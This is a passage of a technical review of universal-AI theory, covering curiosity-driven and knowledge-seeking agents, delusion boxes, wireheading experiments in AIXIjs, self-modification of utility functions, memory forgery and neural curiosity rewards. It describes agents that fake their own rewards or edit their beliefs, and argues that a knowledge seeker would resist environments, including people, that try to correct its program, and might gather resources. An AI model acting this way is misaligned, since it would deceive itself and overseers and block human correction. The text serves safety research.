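Neither Inq nor BayesExp keeps the knowledge seeker's resistance to the box, because both maximise observed reward when they are not exploring. For Inq, this follows from its optimality theorem. Suppose honest behaviour earns at most 0.5 per step, and a box that is always available can show a reward of 1. The best achievable value is then 1, and the theorem guarantees that Inq's value approaches 1. Once its value exceeds 0.99, honest steps can make up at most 2 per cent of its discounted future. BayesExp has the weaker guarantee, so it must use the box almost all the time on average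 over its life.

Curiosity makes such an agent more likely than AIXI to end up deluded, since AIXI may stop exploring before it finds the box. In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues prove the "Try Everything" lemma. In any situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable course of action, for any fixed number of steps, infinitely often, because it can never rule out an environment in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. These courses of action include ordering the box to show a reward of 1. The general lemma assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. A working box would violate this assumption, but Cohen and colleagues note that BayesExp and Inq try everything even without it.

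### Reward plus a bonus for learning

A simpler way to combine the two goals is to add them. At each step, the agent's utility is its reward plus $\lambda$ times its information gain in bits, where the designer chooses $\lambda$:

$$u = r + \lambda\,\mathrm{IG}$$

If the box can replace the reward and let everything else through, this bonus offers no protection unless the agent could learn something from the true reward. Otherwise the agent learns as much with the box as without it and also collects the maximum reward, so it uses the box from the start.

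The bonus matters only if faking the reward also blocks the agent's view. Suppose the box then gives a reward of 1 and no information, while an honest step gives a reward of 0.5 and an expected gain of $g$ bits. The agent prefers the honest step as long as $0.5 + \lambda g > 1$, so it returns to the box once

$$g < \frac{0.5}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the honest activity is flipping the coin of unknown bias from earlier. The first flip yields 0.28 bits of information on average, and later flips yield less and less.

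| $\lambda$ | Gain below which the agent prefers the box | Honest flips before it returns to the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 bits | about 12 |
| 100 | 0.005 bits | about 140 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 bits | about 1,440 |

Making the bonus ten times larger keeps the agent from deluding itself for about ten times as long, but it always goes back to self-delusion because the information gained from each coin flip falls towards zero, even though the total available has no upper limit. To keep the agent flipping, the designer would have to raise $\lambda$ in step with the number of flips, until the reward had little effect on the agent's choices.

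If the agent's prior has finite entropy, there is a limit on its honest behaviour that also covers agents that plan ahead. Suppose the agent knows that the box works and will live for $m$ steps, without discounting. Using the box throughout is worth $m$. A plan with an expected $N$ honest steps earns at most $0.5N$ from them and $m - N$ from the rest, plus a total learning bonus of at most $\lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. It can match the box only if

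$$N \leq \frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{0.5}$$

With a prior entropy of 3 bits and $\lambda = 10$, this allows at most 60 honest steps on average, however long the agent lives. In the three-bit room, the agent would look three times and then switch the box on permanently.

The result is different if the designer replaces the reward with a utility that depends only on the state of the world behind the box. The imitator then brings about the same states as the box user and expects to learn at least as much, so its total is at least as high for any positive $\lambda$. The bonus also gives the agent a reason to experiment with the box, which is how Hibbard's agent learned to tell the display from the world. But the designer again has to describe the goal in terms that the agent can match to its learned model, and using rewards was supposed to make that unnecessary.

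## What changes when the world can rewrite or destroy the agent?

When an agent can only falsify its inputs, nothing can harm it while it is deluded, so it risks nothing by using the delusion box. In their second setting, Ring and Orseau remove this protection by placing the agent's program in the inner environment, which can read, change or delete it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the program.

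Each action has three parts and each observation has two:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t,\, c'_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = \langle o''_t,\, c_t \rangle$$

As before, $d_t$ is the program for the delusion box and $a^e_t$ acts on the inner environment. The new part, $c'_t$, is the program the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns the program that will actually run, $c_t$, along with an ordinary observation $o''_t$.

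The planner changes in one place. It used to assume that the agent would pick the best action at every later step. Now it works out what the program then in place would do:

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o = \langle o'',\, c \rangle} \xi(o \mid ha)\,\big[\gamma(t,k)\, u(hao) + v(hao\; c(hao))\big]$$

Here $c(hao)$ is the action that program $c$ would choose after the history $hao$. The agent can therefore foresee that a damaged successor will act badly, but it judges the results by its own utility function $u$.

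### Survival agents

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its program is still the original ($c_t = c_0$) and 0 otherwise.

According to Statement 5, this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In the example, action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Deletion works like a negative reward, so the proof that AIXI stops exploring applies too. Suppose the agent suspects that action 0 has become a shelter that would save it from 20 steps of deletion. Trying action 0 is worth the risk only while the agent assigns this possibility a probability above 1/21, and each failed attempt lowers that probability.

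According to Statement 6, a reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The argument covers a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The original program uses the box to set the reward to 1 and lets all other information through. The reward is then 1 when the original program is running and 0 when it is not, which is the survival agent's utility. Ring and Orseau think real reward maximisers with such a box could behave this way under reasonable circumstances.

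The result depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If it left the reward stuck at 1, the reward maximiser would lose nothing by being replaced, so it would have no reason to survive.

The goal seeker and the predictor also come to resemble survival agents, but using the box blocks their view of the world, so they cannot see threats coming. The goal seeker may first try to make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The predictor has a harder choice, because every look at a complicated world may cause it to make a prediction error.

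### Is the knowledge seeker a survival agent too?

According to Statement 7, the knowledge seeker "cannot be reduced to a survival agent". Ring and Orseau argue this through a stand-in, an agent that scores 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a rewritten agent receives only zeros, which are easy to predict. The stand-in then needs its original program in order to be surprised, but having that program does not guarantee a surprise, so its utility differs from the survival agent's. (The printed argument has its two implication arrows the wrong way round, though the wording is clear.)

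This argument does not hold in noisy worlds. In front of the 16-symbol television, the stand-in mispredicts 15 symbols out of 16 while it survives. Its expected utility is 15/16 per step with the original program and 0 without it. This is the survival agent's utility on a different scale. An information-seeking agent gains nothing from the television, so the stand-in is a poor model of it.

The room with the hidden three-bit string supports Statement 7 more directly. Suppose the environment replaces the agent's program with one that only looks. The new program reads the string in three steps, as the original would have, and the history rules out the same seven worlds. The knowledge seeker loses no utility, because its utility depends on the history and not on whether the current program understands what it has recorded. The survival agent would lose all of its utility.

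A knowledge-seeking agent still has reason to survive as a means of gaining knowledge, because most replacements would explore less well. Ring and Orseau write that the knowledge seeker "must still prevent the environment from modifying it", and that environment includes any people who want to correct its program. The same need to survive could also lead it to gather resources.

Ring and Orseau add that the threat of death makes the agent "somewhat more timorous". For example, suppose the three-bit room also has a cabinet. Opening it reveals 2 bits of information, and then a random mechanism may wipe the agent's program and leave it with blank observations. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no chance of a wipe, the agent opens the cabinet first because it offers the largest single gain. If the chance of a wipe is above 1/9, the agent reads the string first. It then opens the cabinet even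 if the wipe is certain, because there is nothing else left to learn. The survival agent never opens the cabinet if there is any chance of a wipe.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In an earlier companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's program but not change it, so only the agent could modify itself. They used an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit to test whether the same four kinds of agent would modify themselves to their own detriment. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, the offer is a larger reward than the agent could get in any other way, on condition that it gives up every action except a default one. A utility maximiser that believes the offer accepts it, and does very badly if the offer is false.

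Anyone with enough real information to offer could persuade a knowledge seeker to give up its ability to choose. False knowledge would not work, because the agent places no value on it. Suppose an archive will read out 8 bits, but only to an agent that has turned itself into a simpleton. In the three-bit room, the agent would accept this offer for the same reason that it would enter the vault.

### Which self keeps the score?

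An agent that can rewrite its program may also be able to rewrite its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that permanently sets its utility to 1.

The argument about the delusion box does not protect a knowledge seeker from changing its own utility function, because this changes how its knowledge is measured and leaves its observations alone. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, a knowledge seeker's utility is $1 - \rho(h)$, which is the 2011 utility plus 1. In the three-bit room, this utility starts at 0 and can rise to 7/8, while a constant utility function would give 1 immediately.

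Whether the agent makes the change depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future. If it uses the one it will have later, it chooses the constant function. If it uses its present one, it declines, because it foresees that a successor with constant utility would have no reason to look at the string. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Ring and Orseau's planner meets both conditions, since it predicts what the new program will do and keeps $u$ fixed. An agent that did not anticipate the effects could ruin its own program by accident, because it would expect to keep choosing well afterwards.

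The same distinction determines whether an agent can benefit from forgetting. Suppose a button in the three-bit room erases the agent's memory and resets its beliefs. An agent that has read the string could press the button, look three more times and measure another 3 bits of information gain.

If each future self scores its own learning from its own memory, this is a good plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, reading the string once is worth 2.71 bits, while reading and erasing it forever is worth 7.88 bits. The agent would delude itself without falsifying any observations, because it would keep collecting utility while never knowing more than the same three bits.

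The second reading has no value when judged by the present self, which already assigns the true string a probability of 1 and so could not change its beliefs by rereading it. As with the delusion box, an agent that kept its memory could imitate the forgetful one and see everything it saw. So forgetting cannot increase what the present self expects to learn, unless the environment treats forgetful agents differently.

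How the agent measures learning also matters. If it counts the fall in the entropy of its beliefs, including the step at which it erases them, it loses 3 bits by pressing the button and only regains them over the next three looks. The trick works only because the erasure also destroys the record of the loss. The 2011 utility, $-\rho(h)$, measures everything the agent has ruled out so far. Erasing its memory lowers this from −1/8 back to −1, so even a future self that scored only what it remembered would never gain utility by forgetting.

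*Episodic Memory in AI Agents Poses Risks That Should Be Studied and Mitigated* (2025) proposes that users should be able to add or delete an AI agent's memories, but that the agent should not be able to edit them. This would stop an agent from erasing its own memory, but an agent that benefited from forgetting would still have a reason to persuade a user to erase it.

### A forged past

Ring and Orseau's planner receives the true history even after the environment has rewritten the planner's program. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) lets the environment alter the history instead, and examines whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect the change.

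The agent can always check its record by recomputing what it would have done at each step. If the record contains an action it would not have taken, the record is false. But some changes pass this check. For example, the environment can let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from its memory, change the latest remaining observation, and then repeat the process. Every action left in the record is one the agent would have chosen. This can fool any deterministic agent, including a knowledge seeker, and the number of changes can grow without limit.

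An agent with a trustworthy clock could tell that steps were missing from its memory. To fool it, the environment would have to invent a record of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done in a history that never happened. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can do this to a predictor or a reward maximiser infinitely often, because in some environments these agents settle into behaviour that a program can compute. For example, the environment could keep switching the agent's memory between a past in which it saw only zeros and one in which it saw only ones.

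Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can do this to a knowledge seeker more than a finite number of times. Suppose some program could predict all of the agent's actions. The model class would then contain an environment that differs from the true one only when the agent departs from the prediction. The agent would never see the difference, which contradicts the proof that it eventually learns what its other actions would bring. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out a forger that transforms the real record by a fixed rule, without predicting anything.

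This protection would be of limited use in practice. A single successful forgery could wipe out everything the agent had learned. The argument also requires that no program can predict the agent, but any agent running on an ordinary computer without a source of randomness is itself such a program. An environment with a copy of the agent and enough computing power could forge its entire past.

Memory loss also puts deterministic agents at a disadvantage. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and rewards it only for taking a different action from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent repeats that action forever and gets no reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions by flipping a coin gets the reward half the time. A deterministic knowledge seeker whose memory was reset this way after every experiment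 would repeat the same experiment forever.

### Why curiosity can still kill

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated unless some course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. This result may seem to conflict with the proof that information-seeking agents avoid inescapable traps.

The agent is in danger because it has to try everything repeatedly. Suppose one course of action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only by losing the ability to take such actions, which would leave it incapacitated.

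The two results are compatible because an information-seeking agent will still enter a trap to settle a doubt about it, like the agent that was 99.9 per cent sure a pit lay behind the locking door. If the pit is real, that agent's prediction stays wrong by 0.1 percentage points until it goes through the door. The theorem about actions the agent does not take rules out a permanent error of this kind, so the agent must eventually go through.

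Evidence gathered from a safe distance can save such an agent. If it can read a manual, or watch what happens when others go through similar doors, its doubt may shrink towards zero without it having to go through the door itself. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum discussion of the theorem, concludes that "exploration isn't safe" and that a person or another trusted party should explore on the agent's behalf.

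### When the world computes the agent

All the agents so far run on a computer outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats AIXI as a good model of an agent that stands apart from its environment, in contrast to one that is part of it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the outside computer, so that the environment stores the agent and also computes it. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's memory at step $t$, including its program. The designer chooses the initial contents $\pi_1$, up to a fixed length, to maximise $V(\pi_1)$, where

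$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \xi(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

The formula contains no maximum over actions because the designer makes the only real choice, at the start, and the environment computes everything after that.

Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reward maximiser can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The same construction works for knowledge, since an environment could show a blank screen to one program and the hidden string to all others. The guarantee that a knowledge seeker eventually does as well as possible therefore no longer holds. A knowledge seeker that suspected that the environment was singling it out could make a trivial change to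 its own code and look again, which a survival agent would refuse to do.

Agents also run into trouble when their plans depend on future versions of themselves. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that use formal logic to reason about their successors. They showed that some simple approaches allow an agent to put off an important task forever, much as the 2011 knowledge seeker could put off looking at the string.

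In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that Orseau and Ring's framework seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau had already answered a similar complaint in the MIRI interview, where he told critics to "blame the real world" if they found the framework too difficult.

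Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI, called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions in the same way as its observations. They test it on an environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the agent's mixture assigns to a match does not converge to 1, even though the pattern always holds. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 solves this for deterministic environments, but the question remains open for noisy ones. An adversary chooses the actions in the proof, so joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself.

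A knowledge seeker that has to predict its own actions could also be less resistant to self-delusion. Orseau attributed this resistance to the agent already knowing what it would put into the world, but an agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour does not fully know this. Suppose an entropy-seeking agent with two possible actions scored its own actions as if they were observations. It could always take the action it had thought less likely and collect at least 1 bit of Shannon utility per step forever, while learning nothing about its surroundings. A designer could prevent this by scoring only the observations that follow each action.

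Reflective AIXI avoids joint AIXI's difficulty by enlarging the model class. Its hypotheses can consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that lets them describe agents as powerful as reflective AIXI itself, so the class includes the agent's own behaviour. A program can approach such an oracle in the limit, so Wyeth and Hutter also see reflective AIXI as a possible route to practical approximations. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

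## What happens when a Bayesian knowledge seeker is built with limited computing power?

Nobody can run a universal agent as the theory defines it, so anyone who builds one has to shrink its model class and shorten its planning. Aslanides did both in AIXIjs, a program of about 6,000 lines that runs in a web browser. It contains a reward maximiser modelled on AIXI, all three knowledge seekers, BayesExp and several other agents. The agents share almost all their code, and a knowledge seeker differs from the reward maximiser only in the line that defines its utility. Aslanides and colleagues used AIXIjs for the first experiments on AIXI's variants, published in 2017. Until then, theorists had studied only how these agents behave in the very long run.

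### The maze and the planner

The agent starts in the top left corner of a maze of 10 × 10 tiles. At each step it moves in one of four directions or stands still, and observes which neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a large reward three times out of four while the agent stands there. The agent can tell the dispenser from an empty tile only by this reward. Each agent had 50 runs of 200 steps, all in the same maze.

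The agents planned six steps ahead. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are 15,625 possible action sequences, before counting what the agent might observe. The planner therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures (600 per decision) and picks the first action with the best average result. The discount factor was 0.99, so the six steps carried only about 6 per cent of the total weight in the agents' utility, and the planner ignored the rest.

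To decide which action $a$ to simulate next, the planner gives each one a score and takes the highest:

$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T(a)}}$$

Here $\hat V(a)$ is the average utility of the simulated plans that began with $a$, $m$ is the number of steps in a plan, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest utilities that one step can bring. Dividing by $\beta - \alpha$ puts different agents on the same scale. The second term is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried, where $T$ is the number of simulations so far, $T(a)$ is the number that began with $a$, and $C$ is a constant.

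### Two models of the same maze

With the narrow model, the agent knows the layout of the maze, that there is exactly one dispenser, and how often it gives reward. The agent has one hypothesis for each tile where the dispenser could be. Since there are at most 100 such tiles, it can learn at most 6.6 bits in total.

With the richer model, the agent has to learn the layout as well. Even a 6 × 6 grid of walls and empty tiles has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to give each its own hypothesis, so Aslanides gave the agent a separate belief about whether each tile is empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. After $n$ visits to a tile without a reward, the agent believes with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the tile is empty. This probability never reaches 1, so the agent always has a little more to learn, even about familiar tiles.

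Exact information gain took too much computation in the richer model, so Aslanides used a substitute. The program rescales the tiles' probabilities of being a dispenser so that they add up to 1, then measures the entropy of the result. If 50 tiles each have an even chance, a first visit to one of them lowers this entropy by about 0.002 bits on average, whereas the exact information gain is 0.28 bits, the same as for the first flip of a coin of unknown bias. A second visit is worth less than the first on either measure, so the agent still prefers new tiles. But the experiments with the richer model tested an approximation of the information-seeking agent.

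### Who explored, and why

The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Agent | Richer model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

With the narrow model, all three agents stop deliberately exploring once they find the dispenser. The first reward rules out every other location, leaving a single hypothesis. The information-seeking agent expects to gain nothing from any action, so it wanders, because it breaks ties at random. The entropy-seeking agents stay at the dispenser because its payouts are now the only thing they cannot predict. Each step there is worth 0.81 bits of Shannon utility, however long they stay.

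The information-seeking agent's lead of 11 points with this model therefore comes at least partly from aimless wandering. The lead is also only a little over two standard errors, because the runs varied so much. An agent finds the dispenser early or late by chance. One that finds it on the tenth step has learned everything its model allows while most of the maze is still unvisited, so the share of tiles visited is a poor measure of knowledge in this condition.

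Aslanides also tried a class in which the agent was unsure only of its starting position. The agent worked out where it was within a few steps and then had no reason to explore.

The richer model gives a fairer test, and the information-seeking agent leads Square by more than ten standard errors under it. The information-seeking agent had visited over 90 per cent of the maze after 100 steps. The entropy-seeking agents were again drawn to noise, and under this model every tile looks slightly noisy. After ten visits to an empty tile, an agent still assigns a probability of 1/12 to a reward on the next step. It expects a Shannon utility of 0.41 bits from staying, although the exact information gain would be only 0.05 bits.

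That does not explain why Shannon did so much worse than Square, since both seek entropy. Aslanides suspects the planner is the cause, because it must be given the largest utility possible in one step. Shannon utility, unlike Square, has no maximum, so Aslanides had to choose a value and set it to 1,000 bits. This is far too high for the maze. An observation with a probability of 1 in 200 has a Shannon utility of less than 8 bits.

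If the planner has shared its 600 simulations equally among the five actions, with $C = 1$, its formula gives each action a bonus of about 0.23. An action that brought one extra bit at every step would lead the others by only 0.001, so the planner would keep spreading its simulations almost evenly over good and bad plans. A limit that was too low would cause the opposite problem, because one lucky simulation of a rare event could outweigh everything else. Aslanides presents this only as a possible cause.

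In a separate demonstration, Aslanides placed a tile beside the starting position. The tile produced random observations from a large set. The Square and Shannon agents stayed and watched it, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. All of the information-seeking agent's hypotheses treated the tile as random, so the demonstration confirms only that the formula works when the designer has already told the agent which source is noise.

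With the narrow model, both entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than the reward maximiser, a result that remains unexplained. They stayed at the dispenser because it was noisy, and it was also the only source of reward. But a reward maximiser with the same beliefs and good planning should do at least as well on average. Giving its planner 2,000 simulations per decision did not help. Aslanides considered a bug in the planner but thought it unlikely. Until someone explains this result, the smaller differences between agents are hard to interpret.

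The task was also easy for a curious agent. Cohen and colleagues, who later used the same software, point out that exploring a gridworld well only requires visiting new tiles. An agent there never has to design an experiment or work out which of two instruments to trust.

### The wireheading tile

Another of Aslanides's mazes contains a blue tile. Once the agent steps on it, the program replaces every later reward with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The reward maximiser searches for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it. Afterwards every action brings the same reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

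Aslanides reports this experiment only for the reward maximiser. The software already included the knowledge seekers, so running them in the same maze would have taken little extra work. The experiment confirms what Ring and Orseau said about reward but does not test their central claim about knowledge.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) knew of no other experimental test of the theory when they wrote *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They added more tiles to the software, including one that made the agent see gold on every side wherever it went, much like a delusion box. Their agents also maximised reward. Those that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tiles, while weaker planners sometimes missed the opportunity.

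Under the narrow model, rewards are an information-seeking agent's only evidence of where the dispenser is. Stepping on the blue tile would therefore end its learning, and an agent that foresaw this would avoid the tile. But once it had found the dispenser, it would wander at random and eventually reach every accessible tile in the closed maze, including the blue one.

Majha and colleagues also describe how an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might tamper with its own memory by overwriting those beliefs. A knowledge seeker's utility depends on its beliefs, which AIXIjs stores as a list of numbers. If an agent in the three-bit room could edit such a list, it might set one weight to 1 and the other seven to 0. The entropy of its beliefs would fall from 3 bits to 0 without the agent looking at the string.

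Whether the agent would edit its weights depends on how the programmer wrote the planner. If the planner predicts which weights will be in memory and computes their entropy, the edit scores the full 3 bits. If the planner instead uses the agent's present beliefs to calculate how much the agent would learn about the string, the edit scores nothing, because the new weights have no connection with the string. The two calculations give the same result as long as only Bayes' rule changes the weights, so a programmer could easily write the first while intending the second.

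### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The theorems about what knowledge seekers learn assume that the true environment is in the model class. An experimenter who designs a maze can easily include it in the class, but a robot in an ordinary building would almost certainly encounter something its programmer had left out.

Suppose the maze contained two dispensers, and the agent used the narrow model. The first reward would convince it that it had found the only dispenser. The entropy of its beliefs would be zero, so by its own measure it would have nothing left to learn and would never look for the second. If it happened to reach the second dispenser and receive a reward, its one remaining hypothesis would have given that observation a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

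An agent with a wrong model can also keep expecting new information forever. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time or 25 per cent, and gives them equal weight, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so the agent's belief depends only on how far heads are ahead of tails. With a fair coin, that lead keeps returning to zero. Each time it does, the agent again gives the two hypotheses equal weight and expects 0.19 bits of information from the next flip.

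In 10,000 flips, the agent will be at even odds about 80 times on average. If the designer measures information gain as the divergence of new beliefs from old, the gains from those 80 flips alone add up to 15 bits, although the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. If the designer measures it as the fall in entropy, the total cannot exceed 1 bit, but the agent keeps expecting a gain and keeps coming back for more flips.

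So the information-seeking agent can also get stuck on noise. Adding the fair coin as a third hypothesis would fix this case, but a designer who does not know what the agent will encounter cannot add every such hypothesis by hand, and each one adds computation to every simulated step.

### Knowledge beyond the horizon

An agent that plans six steps ahead gives no value to anything it could learn on the seventh. This does little harm while unfamiliar tiles are nearby, because the agent can move from one to the next. But once it has learned everything within six steps, it has no reason to head for unfamiliar tiles farther away.

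Suppose the agent stands at the closed end of a straight corridor, and the only thing left to learn is 20 tiles away. No six-step plan would teach it anything, so it chooses at random among its five actions, only one of which moves it forwards. It takes 525 steps on average to cover the 14 tiles needed to bring the unfamiliar tile within its horizon. An agent that planned 20 steps ahead would walk straight there.

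Cohen and colleagues suspect that a related problem caused Thompson sampling's poor results in their 20 × 20 mazes. When the agent picked a hypothesis that placed the dispenser farther away than it could plan, it moved at random. BayesExp and Inq always had a reason to visit the edge of the explored area.

Planning further ahead takes much more computation. With five possible actions at each step, there are 15,625 possible action sequences over six steps and about 244 million over twelve. Aslanides found that a longer horizon by itself made little difference to an agent that knew its maze and sought reward, because the number of simulations needed to plan well grows exponentially with the horizon.

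### A box that runs a pseudorandom generator

An agent with limited computing power may be unable to work out what a delusion box will show, even if it wrote the box's program itself. In that case, the imitator argument no longer applies.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long series of bits that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commonly used generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. An agent could use the same method to program the delusion box, making it ignore the inner environment and display one bit of the encrypted step number at each step. The program contains no randomness, so it meets Hibbard's condition that the box cannot generate random observations.

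Finzi and colleagues prove that how random such a series looks depends on the observer's computing power. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits, but an observer limited to efficient computation can do little better than treat it as a million coin flips. The result assumes that secure generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture.

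An agent's gain from the box therefore depends on what it can compute. The table compares four agents that leave the generator running for a million steps, during which it displays one bit per step.

| Agent | Gain from the first symbol | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited reasoner that knows the program and seed | 0 | 0 |
| Shannon agent that cannot predict the output | 1 bit | 1,000,000 bits |
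| Information-seeking agent with 1,024 candidate generators | about 1 bit | at most 10 bits |
| Information-seeking agent that treats the output as coin flips | 0 | 0 |

The unlimited reasoner already knows every symbol of the output, so neither kind of utility gives it a reason to watch. A Shannon agent with limited computing power can't distinguish the output from the television's noise.

The third agent can run each of its 1,024 candidates but does not know which one is in the box, perhaps because it did not record the seed. Each symbol rules out about half of the remaining candidates. When only one is left, the agent has nothing more to learn from the box. The chance of this is about 97 per cent after 15 symbols. The agent can expect to gain at most 10 bits of information from this box, which is the entropy of its prior.

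That limit applies to one seed. If the agent can load new seeds without keeping track of them, and treats each as a fresh question, it can gain another 10 bits from each one. So an information-seeking agent is most at risk when it has enough computing power to identify a generator from its output but not enough to predict that output. With a 256-bit seed, it could not test the candidates, and if it fell back on the hypothesis of a fair coin, the box would not attract it.

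It is debatable whether the third agent deludes itself. It learns nothing about the inner environment, but it does learn something it did not know. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create information for a limited observer. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. By the standard theory, it learned almost nothing, since the rules already determine everything about the game.

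They propose a new measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever remains unpredictable to that observer. Pseudorandom output has almost none, so an agent that sought epiplexity would have no reason to use the generator. But they argue that some simple deterministic programs produce a great deal of structure for a limited observer. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules about cells on a grid produce different kinds of objects that move and interact in predictable ways. Such an agent could load the box with a simulation like this and study it instead of the world. The data-processing inequality would not rule this out, because it does not depend on what the observer can compute.

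### Agents that budget their computation

Perrier (2025) lists the poor treatment of resource limits among the standing criticisms of AIXI. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs below a fixed length and gives each a fixed time per step. Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels (2023), in *QKSA*, object that the designer must choose these limits arbitrarily and that they exclude a good hypothesis that falls just beyond them. A fixed limit also prevents an agent from trading one resource for another, such as memory for time.

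The Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent extends the information-seeking agent to quantum environments. It considers only a fixed set of algorithms for quantum process tomography, which use measurements of an unknown quantum process's results to reconstruct what the process does. It still has upper limits on resources, but within them it gives each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-c}$, where $c$ combines program length, energy, approximation error, memory and running time.

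No single formula for $c$ suits every environment, so the agent copies itself with small random changes to the formula, and the resulting population searches for good trade-offs. Sarkar and colleagues have published a proof of concept. Restricting the hypotheses to tomography algorithms makes the agent practical to run, but the agent can then learn only what those algorithms can describe, as with the narrow model of the maze.

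Penalizing running time would also change how an agent responds to the pseudorandom box. Suppose the generators are slow to run, so the agent gives all 1,024 candidates a combined weight of only 1/1,000 and the rest to a fair coin. It would expect to learn about 0.02 bits in total from the box, instead of 10, so it would value almost anything in the inner environment more.

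## Do neural curiosity methods keep the resistance?

An agent that learns from camera images cannot keep a separate belief about every possible world. Engineers instead give it a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. This network usually has a single set of weights and no probability distribution over hypotheses whose entropy could fall, so designers replace information gain with a quantity the network can compute. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a second network, the policy, to maximize this quantity as its reward.

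The argument that knowledge-seeking agents resist the delusion box relied on the agent already knowing what it would put into its own inputs. But a neural agent's policy can choose an input that its world model has not yet learned to predict, so the agent may be able to surprise itself.

### Four substitutes for information gain

Prediction error is the simplest substitute. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

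$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current image, $a_t$ is the action and $\phi$ is a compressed description of an image. In practice, they use the squared distance between the predicted and actual descriptions. This is Shannon utility with one network's prediction in place of the mixture, so noise attracts the agent even if its world model is perfect.

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, stays closest to the ideal. It keeps a probability distribution $q$ over the network's weights $\theta$, and its reward is how far a new observation moves that distribution:

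$$r_t = \mathrm{KL}(q_{t+1}(\theta) \,\|\, q_t(\theta))$$

"Variational" means that $q$ has a convenient shape, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, fitted as closely as possible to the true Bayesian beliefs. If the fit is imprecise, $q$ can change even when the agent has learned nothing. Many different sets of weights also make the same predictions, so beliefs about the weights can change without beliefs about the world changing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes such methods as theoretically appealing but computationally demanding and hard to scale to images.

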